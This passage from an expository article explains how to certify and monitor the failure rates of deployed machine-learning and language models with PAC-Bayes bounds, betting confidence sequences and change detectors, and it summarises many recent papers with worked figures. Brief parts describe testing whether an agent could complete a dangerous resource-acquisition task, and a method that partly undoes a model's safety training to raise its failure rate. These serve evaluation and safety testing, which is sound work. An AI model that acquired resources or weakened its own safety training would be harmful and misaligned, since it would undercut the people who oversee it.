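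An older PAC-Bayes approach, domain adaptation, adds terms to the bound for the difference between source and target. One term compares how often predictors drawn from the posterior disagree on the two sets of inputs, which the company can estimate without labels. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses such a bound as a penalty when recalibrating a forecaster during deployment. This procedure could forecast well even if the bound's assumptions fail.

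### Recent windows and restarts

When labels for current messages are available, the company can leave out old data by restarting the bound, as it does after a change of prior. The average conditional risk since the restart is more relevant to the present, but the bound on it uses fewer messages. If the company wants guarantees for several windows to hold together, it must also split δ among them.

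The table shows bounds for the earlier filter, which had 9 failures in its first 9,000 messages and 20 in its last 1,000. The bounds use the kl form with γ = ½, for a single filter.

| Messages covered | Added to log(1/δ) | Bound on average failure rate | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0 | 0.46% | 0.29% |
| Last 1,000, the only window, planned in advance | 0 | 3.3% | 2% |
| Last 1,000, after a first restart | log 6 = 1.8 | 3.7% | 2% |
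| Last 1,000, as the tenth of consecutive blocks | log 110 = 4.7 | 4.3% | 2% |
| Last 1,000, with any starting point allowed | about 18.2 | 6.9% | 2% |

The shares of δ follow the rule for changes of prior. In the last row, each possible starting point s has its own share, δ/((s + 1)(s + 2)). That bound is looser than the 4.6% implied by the certificate for all 10,000 messages, which needed no further share of δ.

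With short windows, the company cannot certify a low failure rate for long. With no failures and γ close to 1, the bound is about 1 − e^(−L/t). If the company uses blocks of 1,000 messages and divides δ in this way, the bound for a block with no failures is 0.48% in the second block and 0.55% in the third. From the third block on, the company cannot certify a rate of 0.5%, even for a block with no failures. It could instead allow each block's certificate a 5% chance of being wrong, but then up to five of 100 certificates would be wrong on average.

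A restart may depend on the data, for example when an alarm suggests that the risk has risen, but the new count must begin when the company decides to restart. If the company notices the change only at message 9,500 and restarts there, the first restart adds 1.8 to log(1/δ). Backdating the start to message 9,001 would require the bound that allows every starting point.

Without that correction, a company could choose a window in which the filter happened to do well. In 10,000 messages, a filter with a constant 2% failure rate typically has a run of about 260 without a failure. Treating that run as a window planned in advance would give an upper bound of 1.1%, well below the true rate.

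## How can a monitor detect that a deployed model's risk has risen?

A certificate is an upper bound on the risk, which lets the company claim that the failure rate is low, and δ limits the chance that this claim is wrong. A monitor tests whether the risk has exceeded a tolerated level, so it needs a lower bound, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm. The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that the filter is safe. For example, 100 messages without a failure give no reason for an alarm, but a filter with a 2% failure rate has a 13% chance of producing such a run.

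### An alarm built from two bounds

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare the risk in deployment with the risk in an earlier test. Before deployment, the company tries the filter on a labelled sample and calculates an upper bound U on the source risk R_S, which is the failure rate under the conditions of that test. During deployment, it keeps updating a time-uniform lower bound L_t on the running average R_t of the conditional risks. The alarm sounds at the first t for which

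L_t > U + ε_tol,

where ε_tol is the increase in risk that the company will tolerate. A fixed-time bound is enough for U because the test sample does not grow.

An alarm is false if R_t ≤ R_S + ε_tol at every t. In that case, as long as both bounds are correct,

L_t ≤ R_t ≤ R_S + ε_tol ≤ U + ε_tol

at every t, and the alarm cannot sound. A false alarm therefore requires one of the bounds to fail. If U fails with probability at most δ_S, and L_t ever fails with probability at most δ_T, the chance of a false alarm during the whole deployment is at most δ_S + δ_T, however often the company checks.

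The lower bound has to remain valid while the risk changes. For drifting data, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical Bernstein mixture from Howard and colleagues, because the betting bounds they use elsewhere assume a constant mean. Uncertainty about the source risk makes the alarm less sensitive. In their simulations, with a test sample of 1,000, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed source error, so with a tolerance of 5 points, L_t had to exceed that error by about 7.5 points to trigger an alarm.

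None of the monitors in this section uses a PAC-Bayes term, because the company froze its filter before deployment and the KL divergence is zero for a single predictor fixed in advance. The company would need a PAC-Bayes term or a union bound if it used the monitored messages to choose among filters and wanted the guarantee to cover its choice.

The alarm is not triggered by changes in the data that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of digits and then fed it altered ones, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of three kinds of alteration, only shifting the digits triggered the alarm consistently. In a test with photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog did. In both tests the shift began when monitoring began, so the results do not show how quickly the alarm reacts after a long period of good performance. They also simulated an alternative,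 conformal test martingales, which test whether the data still look like independent draws from one source. These martingales missed a harmful shift that was present from the first message, and they behaved similarly under a harmful slow drift and a harmless one.

### Testing the risk at every step

Because a running average can hide a recent rise in risk, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the conditional risk μ_i has stayed at or below a limit ε at every step. An imaginary bettor stakes money on losses above ε, and after t steps has

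Π (1 + λ_i(f(Z_i, θ) − ε))

pounds, where each stake λ_i depends only on the past and lies between 0 and 1/ε. If every μ_i is at most ε, Ville's inequality limits the chance that this wealth ever reaches 1/δ, which triggers the alarm, to δ. An alarm is evidence that the risk exceeded ε at some step, though it may have fallen again since.

Timans and colleagues tested this monitor on three streams: photographs with a growing share of outliers, satellite images from successive years, and sensor readings from a decaying naval gas turbine. Both ε and δ were 10%, and a label arrived at every step. The table shows the average number of steps between the true violation and the alarm, over 50 runs and about 100 decision thresholds. The "observed average" method raises an alarm when the average loss passes 10%.

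| Stream | Observations used | Observed average | Betting | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | all | 408 | 563 | 807 |
| Outliers | last 50 | 77 | 349 | 833 |
| Satellite images | all | 166 | 262 | 324 |
| Satellite images | last 365 | 137 | 239 | 329 |
| Gas turbine | all | 1,373 | 1,416 | 3,527 |
| Gas turbine | last 200 | 293 | 419 | 1,178 |

The observed average is fastest, but it has no guarantee. When computed over the last 50 observations of the outlier stream, its false-alarm rate exceeded 10% at 71% of the thresholds. The betting monitor raised no false alarms in these experiments. Larger batches reduced the number of steps it took to raise an alarm, but not the number of labels it needed. With ten labels per step and a window of 50 steps, its delay on the outlier stream fell from 349 steps to 176, but the number of labels rose from 349 to about 1,760. The betting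 monitor's guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it does not hold if an operator keeps switching to whichever threshold has not yet caused an alarm.

### Why a long good period delays the alarm

Suppose the company tolerates a failure rate of 0.5% for the filter in the previous section, and the filter's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2% after 9,000 messages. The running average of the true rate takes another 2,400 messages to pass 0.5%, so any earlier alarm from a monitor of that average would be false. The monitor then needs more messages to establish that the average is too high.

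A bettor faces a similar delay. The best constant stake against a failure rate of 2% is λ = 3.0, which multiplies the bettor's wealth by 4 after each failure and by 0.985 after each correct classification. During the 9,000 good messages, log wealth falls to about −124. It then rises by an average of 0.0128 per message and takes another 9,900 messages to reach log 20 = 3.0. Even the best constant stake chosen with knowledge of the whole stream would take about 3,800.

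Timans and colleagues use an adaptive stake that is zero while the estimated average loss is below ε. This avoids losing wealth during the good period. But if the estimate uses the whole history, the bettor stakes nothing until the observed average passes 0.5%, which again takes about 2,400 messages. Estimating the average from recent messages shortens the wait and keeps the guarantee, because the stake still depends only on the past. Dropping old factors from the wealth itself would remove the guarantee, because Ville's inequality does not cover a product over a moving window.

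Their analysis of a constant stake gives the same picture in a formula. If the filter makes no errors for T steps and its risk then exceeds ε by an amount μ, the expected delay is about

(log(1/δ) + λεT)/(λμ).

The approximation is accurate only for small stakes, but it shows that the delay grows in proportion to T.

### Restarts and a different guarantee

The remedy is to keep starting new tests, so that one of them begins close to the change and includes little of the earlier, low-risk data. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. A theorem that Gary Lorden published in 1971 shows that if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

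For betting tests, this follows from adding up the wealth of all the bettors. One new bettor joins at each step with one pound, and no bettor is expected to gain while the risk stays within the tolerance. The expected total wealth when the alarm sounds is therefore at most the expected number of steps until the alarm. Some bettor must have at least 1/δ pounds when it sounds, so the expected number of steps is at least 1/δ.

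If the thousands of bettors all use the same constant stake, the company can track a single log wealth instead of one for each bettor, resetting it to zero whenever it becomes negative. This is the CUSUM rule, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

A guarantee on the average time to a false alarm is much weaker than one on the lifetime probability of a false alarm. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed average is only 20 messages. To raise it to 100,000 messages, the company has to raise the alarm threshold from 20 pounds to 100,000 pounds. By the same argument about total wealth, the chance of a false alarm within the first m messages is then at most m/100,000, or 10% for the first 10,000. There is still no limit on the number of false alarms over an indefinite deployment.

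The company can also restart and keep a lifetime guarantee by dividing δ among the tests, in the same shares as for changes of prior. The next table compares these options for the filter above. Every bettor uses λ = 3.0 except the one in the first row. The delays are calculated as if log wealth grew at its average rate.

| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Delay after 9,000 good messages | After 90,000 |
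|---|---|---|---|
| One test from the start, best constant stake in hindsight | 5% chance of any | 3,800 | 28,000 |
| New test every 1,000 messages, dividing δ | 5% chance of any | 600 | 940 |
| New test at every message, dividing δ | 5% chance of any | 1,650 | 2,000 |
| New test at every message, threshold of 100,000 pounds | one per 100,000 messages on average | 900 | 900 |

The figures for a new test every 1,000 messages apply when the change coincides with a restart. Otherwise the delay can be about 500 messages longer. Under a lifetime guarantee with restarts, the delay grows only logarithmically with the age of the system, and under the average guarantee it does not grow. At these ages, the lifetime guarantee with occasional restarts slows detection little or not at all.

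With restarted tests, an alarm counts as false only if the risk has stayed within the tolerance over every period that a test covers, not just on average since deployment.

Sometimes the company has no tolerated risk level and wants to detect any change from a previously constant risk. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, first consider a single confidence sequence that starts with the first message. It signals a change when a new interval fails to overlap an earlier one. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, but the detection delay grows with the length of the period before the change, roughly as its square root when that period is long. Their main method adds, at each time, a second confidence sequence that runs backwards from the newest message. It raises an alarm when the forward and backward sequences have no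 value in common. The average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2δ), so δ = 0.001 guarantees an average of only 500 messages before a false alarm.

### Both guarantees on mortgage data

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied both kinds of guarantee to models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. Xu's main tests do not concern a failure rate. When interest rates fall, more borrowers refinance, and a model can predict too few early repayments while still ranking the loans well. To separate the two, let x be the log-odds that the model assigns to a loan, and suppose that the true probability of early repayment in month t is

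σ(α_t + β_t x),

where σ is the logistic function. The intercept α_t captures the overall level. The slope β_t measures how strongly the scores relate to the outcomes, and a fall means that differences between scores say less about who will repay early.

Given the number of early repayments in a month, the probability that they came from one particular set of loans depends on the slope β_t but not on the intercept α_t. The ratio of this probability under two slopes can therefore serve as that month's betting factor, however interest rates change. This requires the outcomes within a month to be independent, given the past and α_t.

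Xu used loans from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company, with 20,000 loans in each monthly test. The data from January 2016 to August 2025 were held back until the analysis was fixed. One model was retrained every January and another was frozen in 2015. A test with a fixed start, which has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, checked whether the slope had fallen below 0.646. It raised no alarm for either model. The other test started a new confidence sequence for the slope every month and signalled a change when no slope value lay in all of them. It signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and, in a supplementary run, a rise for the retrained model in August 2019.

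These results are compatible. The frozen model's slope over the whole period was about 0.76, well above 0.646, so the restarted test had detected a change that the company might tolerate. The rise for the retrained model was not a deterioration. The restarted test guarantees an average of only 20 months before a false alarm, but in simulations with a constant slope of 0.759 over the same 116 months, it raised one in only 4.1% of runs for the retrained model and 1.6% for the frozen one.

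### Monitoring without labels

All the tests above need to know whether the model was right. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, tried to do without this information for models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data. With labels, the scheme of Podkopaev and Ramdas carries over, and R_t becomes the average risk of the successive versions in use. Without labels, Schirmer and colleagues replace the loss with a proxy, usually the model's own uncertainty, and flag each item whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. For a 0/1 loss,

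failure rate = P(flagged) − P(flagged but correct) + P(not flagged but wrong).

The company can observe only the share of messages that are flagged. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, on average over the deployment, the share of messages that are flagged but correct exceeds its value in the source data by no more than the share that are wrong but not flagged. The average failure rate is then at least the average share of flagged messages minus the share that were flagged but correct in the source data.

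Suppose that 3% of messages in the original test were flagged and 2% were flagged but correct. If the flagged share rises to 8% in deployment, the bound implies a failure rate of at least 6%. But the filter may be uncertain about the new messages because they are unfamiliar, and still fail on only 1% of them. In that case the assumption is wrong and the alarm is false. Checking the assumption requires labels from the deployment.

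In experiments on altered photographs, yearbook portraits and satellite images, the label-free bound usually stayed close to the bound that used labels. Under severe image noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It also detected a model that had collapsed into predicting a single class. However, the assumption failed throughout the severe-noise test for the model that did not adapt, the case most like the company's frozen filter. For methods that adjust only a network's last layer, the model's uncertainty was too weak a signal, and distance from typical examples of each class worked better.

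No proxy can reveal a change that leaves the distribution of inputs the same. If fraudsters change which messages are fraudulent without changing how messages look, a frozen filter's inputs and outputs have the same distribution as before, so a monitor that uses only those is no more likely to sound an alarm. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested a combination of proxies on about 590,000 card transactions with artificially added drift. The proxies detected every case in which the inputs changed and missed the drift that altered only the relation between inputs and fraud.

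### Adding a few labels

A small random sample of labels removes the need to trust the proxy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing labels, and estimate the risk at each step by

η × (average guessed loss on unlabelled items) + average of (true loss − η × guessed loss) on labelled items.

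The labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution, so the two guessed terms cancel in expectation and the estimate is unbiased however bad the guesses are. Good guesses reduce its variance, and the monitor sets the weight η from past data to get this reduction. The monitor then passes the estimates to the two-bound alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled items per step, and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

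| Task | True running risk passes the limit | Alarm with guessed labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification with growing noise | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Language model facing harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

A label-free monitor raised no alarm in the image test. Guessed labels brought the alarm forward by a modest 30 to 40 steps, but the gain grew with the quality of the guesses. On the language task, the average alarm came at step 509 with labels from a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1.

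### Late labels

In many applications labels do arrive, but too late for a quick alarm. Solozobov notes that a company learns whether a card payment was fraudulent days or weeks later, when customers report charges they did not make. If a company handles 1,000 messages a day and labels take 30 days, it handles 30,000 messages after a change before it sees the first label for any of them. The fastest monitor in the restart table would then need less than a day's worth of labels, so waiting for labels causes nearly all the delay.

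The two-bound alarm can use late labels, but the outcome must not affect how soon a label is entered. Customers may report a missed fraud within days, while the company can call a message harmless only after, say, 60 days without a complaint. If the company enters results as they come in, failures are counted sooner and the failure rate looks too high. Scoring every message after exactly 60 days avoids this bias. If staff label only the messages that look suspicious, the monitor measures the risk on those messages rather than on all messages. If the company chooses messages at random and records each message's probability of being chosen, it can correct for the selection with importance weights, as in off-policy evaluation.

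While it waits, the company can use a proxy to decide where to spend its labelling budget. If uncertain classifications suddenly rise, the company has reason to have staff label a random sample of new messages immediately. It can then start a new test on that sample, give the test its own share of δ, and base the alarm on true outcomes.

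## Can a failure-rate certificate be kept up to date during deployment?

A company that learns the true outcome of some of its messages can publish an upper limit on its model's failure rate and revise that limit after every new outcome. With a time-uniform bound, the guarantee holds however often the company revises the limit. But the company has to make certain choices before it sees the outcomes, and a low limit requires many labelled trials.

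### The procedure

1. Define a trial and a failure, and decide how and when staff will label each outcome.
2. Freeze the model, or fix a prior over the models from which the company will choose. Fix δ and the rule for λ, such as a constant value or a mixture.
3. Record the outcome of every trial, in order.
4. Recalculate the bound after each outcome, or as often as is convenient.
5. Publish the latest bound. If the failure rate is constant, the company may publish the lowest bound so far instead.

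If the failure rate can drift, the latest bound applies only to the average conditional risk since the count began. The count has to restart with each new version of the model.

The data may influence some of these decisions but not others.

| Decision | May it depend on the outcomes so far? |
|---|---|
| When to recalculate, publish or stop | Yes |
| Which posterior to use | Yes, at the price of the KL term |
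| The next λ | Yes, but under drift the bound then limits a weighted average |
| Which item to label next | Yes, if the company draws it with known, positive probabilities and reweights the result |
| Whether to leave out an outcome already seen | No |
| What counts as a failure in trials already seen | No |
| δ and the prior | No |

### A limit of 1 in 10,000 with no failures

Suppose the company wants to show that one frozen model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 messages, with δ = 0.05. If the failure rate were m or higher, the chance of n messages in a row without a failure would be at most (1 − m)^n. The company can therefore certify a rate below m after n clean messages if (1 − m)^n ≤ δ, which means

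n ≥ log(1/δ)/(−log(1 − m)).

For m = 1/10,000, this gives 29,956 messages. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the same calculation to a pipeline in which language models translate plain English into a systems-engineering language. All 604 test cases eventually passed, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The company's target is 50 times stricter, so it needs about 50 times as many trials.

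The calculation assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but here the company can also check after every message. The bettor from the coin-betting section who stakes everything against a claimed failure rate, here 1 in 10,000, reaches 20 pounds after the same 29,956 clean messages. A model with a clean record at message 29,956 also had one at every earlier check, so the extra checks give it no additional chances to pass and don't increase the number of messages needed.

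No other valid test, even one that adapts to the data, needs fewer clean trials on average to certify a model that never fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on this average, which for this problem equals the right-hand side of the formula above.

A single failure loses all the money in this bet and ends the test. Even a model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 messages. But the company keeps the upper limit on the failure rate that it had established before the failure. After n clean messages, the same strategy gives a limit of 1 − δ^(1/n), or about 3/n, and these limits hold simultaneously for every n up to the first failure. If the first failure comes after 20,000 clean messages and the rate is constant, the company can still publish a limit of 1.5 in 10,000.

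A more cautious bettor still has money to bet after a failure. The kl form with a fixed γ, introduced in the section on drift, corresponds to a bettor who keeps a fraction of about 1 − γ of their money after each failure. The table gives the number of messages needed to certify a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

| Method | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time test, permitted failures chosen in advance | 29,956 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
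| Bettor who stakes everything | 29,956 | never | never |
| Bettor who keeps 10% after a failure | 33,300 | 58,900 | 84,500 |
| Bettor who keeps half after a failure | 59,900 | 73,800 | 87,600 |
| General betting bound | 92,900 | 130,000 | 157,000 |

The last row uses the bound of Jang and colleagues with a KL divergence of zero. Near 93,000 messages, its regret term g_n adds 6.3 to log(1/δ) = 3.0, which roughly triples the number of clean messages needed. But the company doesn't have to guess the failure rate, and it gets both a lower and an upper limit. If the company expects the model to fail almost never, the bettor who keeps 10% is a much better choice.

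Reclassifying a failure afterwards breaks the guarantee. A model that fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 messages has a 5% chance of handling 29,956 messages without a failure. If staff are willing to excuse one failure, for instance by deciding that the message was ambiguous, the chance of passing rises to 20%.

Repeating the test has a similar effect. Suppose the company patches the model after each failure and starts again with the full δ. Even if the patches achieve nothing, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of passing within 14 attempts is more than half. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the company can divide δ among successive attempts in the same shares it used for changes of prior. The first attempt then needs 36,887 clean messages and the second 47,873.

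### What counts as one trial

A limit on the failure rate applies to whatever the company counted as a trial. This choice matters especially for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects that each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, which violates the independence that PAC bounds require. The martingale bounds remain valid under this dependence, but the limit still depends on whether a trial is a step or a run. If an agent completes 300 runs of 100 steps each without a failure, its average conditional risk per step is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The limit per run is about 1 in 100.

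Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study an extreme case, in which a developer wants to know whether an agent could complete a dangerous task such as acquiring resources. The developer divides the task into milestones, starts the agent just before each one, and records whether it gets past. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, the developer can certify with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 milestone attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the developer can certify the same bound for only ten attempts.

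To establish the 1% limit directly, the developer would have to observe 368 complete campaigns without a success, compared with 40 short tests here. This reduction assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The test provides no evidence for this assumption.

### When the PAC-Bayes term is needed

None of these calculations contains a KL term, because the company fixed the model before the first trial. This remains true if a language model samples its words at random, because the random numbers behind each answer are part of the data point Z and θ is still a single predictor.

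The KL term is needed when the company uses the same data to choose the model and to certify it. If it picks a model with no failures from a list of 100, the penalty rises from log 20 to log 20 + log 100, and the certificate requires about 76,000 messages. The company could instead choose a model on one set of messages and test it on 29,956 new ones. This takes fewer messages in total unless choosing the model uses more than about 46,000.

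The difference is much larger for neural networks. Wu and colleagues reported a divergence of about 1,400 for a fixed prior on MNIST. At that divergence, certifying a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 would require about 14 million messages, even if no network under the posterior ever failed. Their learned prior gave a divergence of 24, which would still require 270,000 messages. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when labelled data are scarce, the model has to learn from all of them, and a limit of several per cent is good enough.

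A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average failure rate of many networks, but companies usually deploy only one. A continuous prior gives every single network a probability of zero, so a posterior concentrated on one network has an infinite KL divergence from the prior. The posterior therefore has to spread its weight over many networks. Suppose 1% of that weight is on networks that fail on 1% of messages, and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but a company that draws one network and ships it has a 1% chance of shipping one that fails 100 times as often as the average. The company could draw a new network for every message, as the theory assumes. More simply, it could draw one network, keep it fixed, and test it on new data, which gives a bound without a KL term.

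### Many certificates at once

Suppose a company issues 100 certificates for different models or customers. To keep the chance that any of them is ever wrong to at most 5%, it can give each one a failure probability of δ/100. This adds log 100 to the penalty and raises the number of clean trials each certificate needs from 29,956 to about 76,000. If the company doesn't know how many certificates it will issue, it can divide δ among them using the same shares as for changes of prior. The tenth certificate then needs about 77,000 clean trials and the hundredth about 122,000.

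The company can announce a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 first and below 1 in 10,000 later without giving the second statement its own share of δ, because one confidence sequence covers every date and every limit.

The company can also use the results so far to choose which candidate to test next. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives each candidate setting its own bettor, whose wealth stays the same while the company tests the others. The company can then concentrate its labels on the most promising candidates, although it still has to divide δ among all the candidates.

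Some companies may prefer to leave δ undivided and accept some false certificates. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested many combinations of language model, task and risk limit with δ = 0.20 for each. One method issued 89 certificates, three of which were false. This is well below 20%, but δ does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. If a company tested 1,000 models that were all worse than the limit, with δ = 0.05 for each, it could issue up to 50 certificates on average, all of them false.

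Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published a rule in 2022 that does limit this share. Given K candidates, the company finds the largest k for which the k wealthiest bettors each have at least K/(kδ) pounds, and certifies their candidates. The expected share of false certificates is then at most δ, however the candidates depend on one another. If 50 of 100 models qualify, each needs only 40 pounds, which takes 36,887 clean trials. The rule must use each bettor's current wealth at a stopping time, because the highest wealth so far can have an infinite mean.

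### Releasing only some answers

Several groups have recently applied confidence sequences and betting to language models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, limit the failure rate among the answers a system releases. Their method is meant for an organisation, such as a hospital, that runs its own specialised model and keeps fine-tuning it. The system samples five answers to each question, uses their level of agreement as a confidence score, and releases the majority answer if the score passes a threshold. An automatic check then determines whether the answer was acceptable.

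The system runs a betting test for each of 15 candidate thresholds. A test's wealth grows when answers that pass its threshold also pass the check. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose test has enough wealth, and releases nothing if no test does. The thresholds share δ equally, and when the system restarts the tests for the jth time period, each share is proportional to 1/j². The table shows results for four of the eight benchmarks.

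| Benchmark | Failure rate of all answers | Limit | Share released | Failure rate of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical exams | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 10.0% | 10% | 56.2% | 7.8% |
| CaseHOLD, legal rulings | 34.0% | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% |

In 480 test streams, which covered eight benchmarks and six limits, the method never exceeded the limit. A competing method, whose guarantee holds at each time separately, exceeded it in 142 of them. The new method also stayed within the limit in 100 replays of five experiments with live fine-tuning, while releasing at least half of the answers. When Khosravi and Huo arranged the questions in adversarial orders, it never exceeded the limit, but in 9 of 16 settings it released nothing.

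The theorem is somewhat weaker than these results suggest. It allows the failure rate to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers, and it assumes that the safe thresholds change little between restarts. The guarantee also covers only failures that the automatic check can detect. If the check's result were available before release, the hospital could withhold every answer that failed.

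Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) claim a PAC-Bayes guarantee for the same task in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*. Their system answers when the average information lift is high enough. The lift measures how much more probable a word is under the model than under a simpler baseline. They report that the method answers 77% of questions at an error rate of 2%.

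The proofs do not support the guarantee. The main theorem limits the average lift, and the step from there to the error rate has no real proof. The calibration algorithm takes the target error rate as an input but never uses it. It also receives no information about which answers were correct, so a model that was confidently wrong every time could pass.

The bound on the lift has errors too. The proof optimizes λ using the divergence, but the inequality is proved only for a λ fixed in advance. The proof assumes a condition on one tail of the distribution and applies it to the other. It also drops the KL term from a bound that is claimed to hold for all baselines at once. The 77% and 2% are therefore experimental results for particular datasets, and a company shouldn't treat them as a certificate.

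*E-valuator* (2025) uses a sequential test to decide, during a single agent run, whether that run is likely to fail. It limits how often the test flags successful runs, but does not bound the agent's overall failure rate.

### Using fewer labels

Labelling is often the main expense. *CELEUS* (2026) evaluates a language model on a fixed pool of questions by selecting those that seem most informative. A second model predicts the remaining scores, and importance weights keep the estimate unbiased even though earlier results influence the selection. The method reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer labelled questions than the alternatives.

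CELEUS divides the failure probability δ between two sources of error, the unlabelled questions in the pool and the difference between the pool and the wider population. It uses Hoeffding's inequality for the second, which adds 1.5 percentage points for a pool of 10,000 questions when 0.025 of δ is assigned to it. Reducing this to 0.01 percentage points would take a pool of about 220 million questions. The method therefore suits measuring ordinary accuracy but not certifying very rare failures.

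Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a model fails when failures are rare. They partly reverse the effect of the model's safety training to make failures more common, measure the failure rate in the altered model, and extrapolate back to the original. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Certifying such a rate directly would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The extrapolation gives an estimate, not an upper limit with a known chance of being wrong, but a company could use it to decide whether the full test is worth running.

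### Searching for failures

Testers often select difficult cases by hand, which makes the results of little use for estimating the average failure rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the system meets a minimum standard in every group of cases above a certain size. If it does, an auditor can't expect to profit from betting against it, whichever groups they choose. The auditor can therefore keep moving to whichever group looks weakest, provided that the cases within it are a random sample.

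One study applied the method to a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes in 28 categories. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the standard of 83%, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The auditor learned to sample more from the weak categories, which found the problem more often than sampling all categories evenly. In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed only 15–25 cases to find the problem.

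Alongside the first hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues test a second, that the auditor's strategy will have found a failing group by a set deadline. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so at most one can be wrongly rejected, and each test can use the full δ. A pass is evidence only about the particular search the auditor used, and in the simulations, auditors with weak strategies often passed systems that did have a failing group.

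A developer who can fix each kind of failure once it appears may care most about the kinds that have not yet appeared. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a time-uniform upper limit on the chance that the next run fails in a new way. This chance cannot rise as testing continues, because each new kind of failure becomes known once it appears.

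That property makes a betting test possible even though the chance being tested changes. If the chance is still at least u, it was at least u at every earlier step. A bettor who stakes money on runs without new kinds of failure therefore cannot expect to gain, and high wealth is evidence that the chance has fallen below u. Many new kinds of failure typically appear early, so the method keeps adding new bettors and divides the initial pound among them. The developer may also publish the lowest limit so far, since the true chance never rises.

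On records of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave tighter limits than one based on the Good–Turing estimator, the classical way to estimate the chance of meeting a new species. Its limits were tighter even when the Good–Turing method had to be valid at only one sample size. The guarantee requires independent test tasks and a consistent rule for deciding whether a failure is new. Li and colleagues also extend it to test tasks whose mix differs from that in deployment, and to cases where a language model does some of the labelling.
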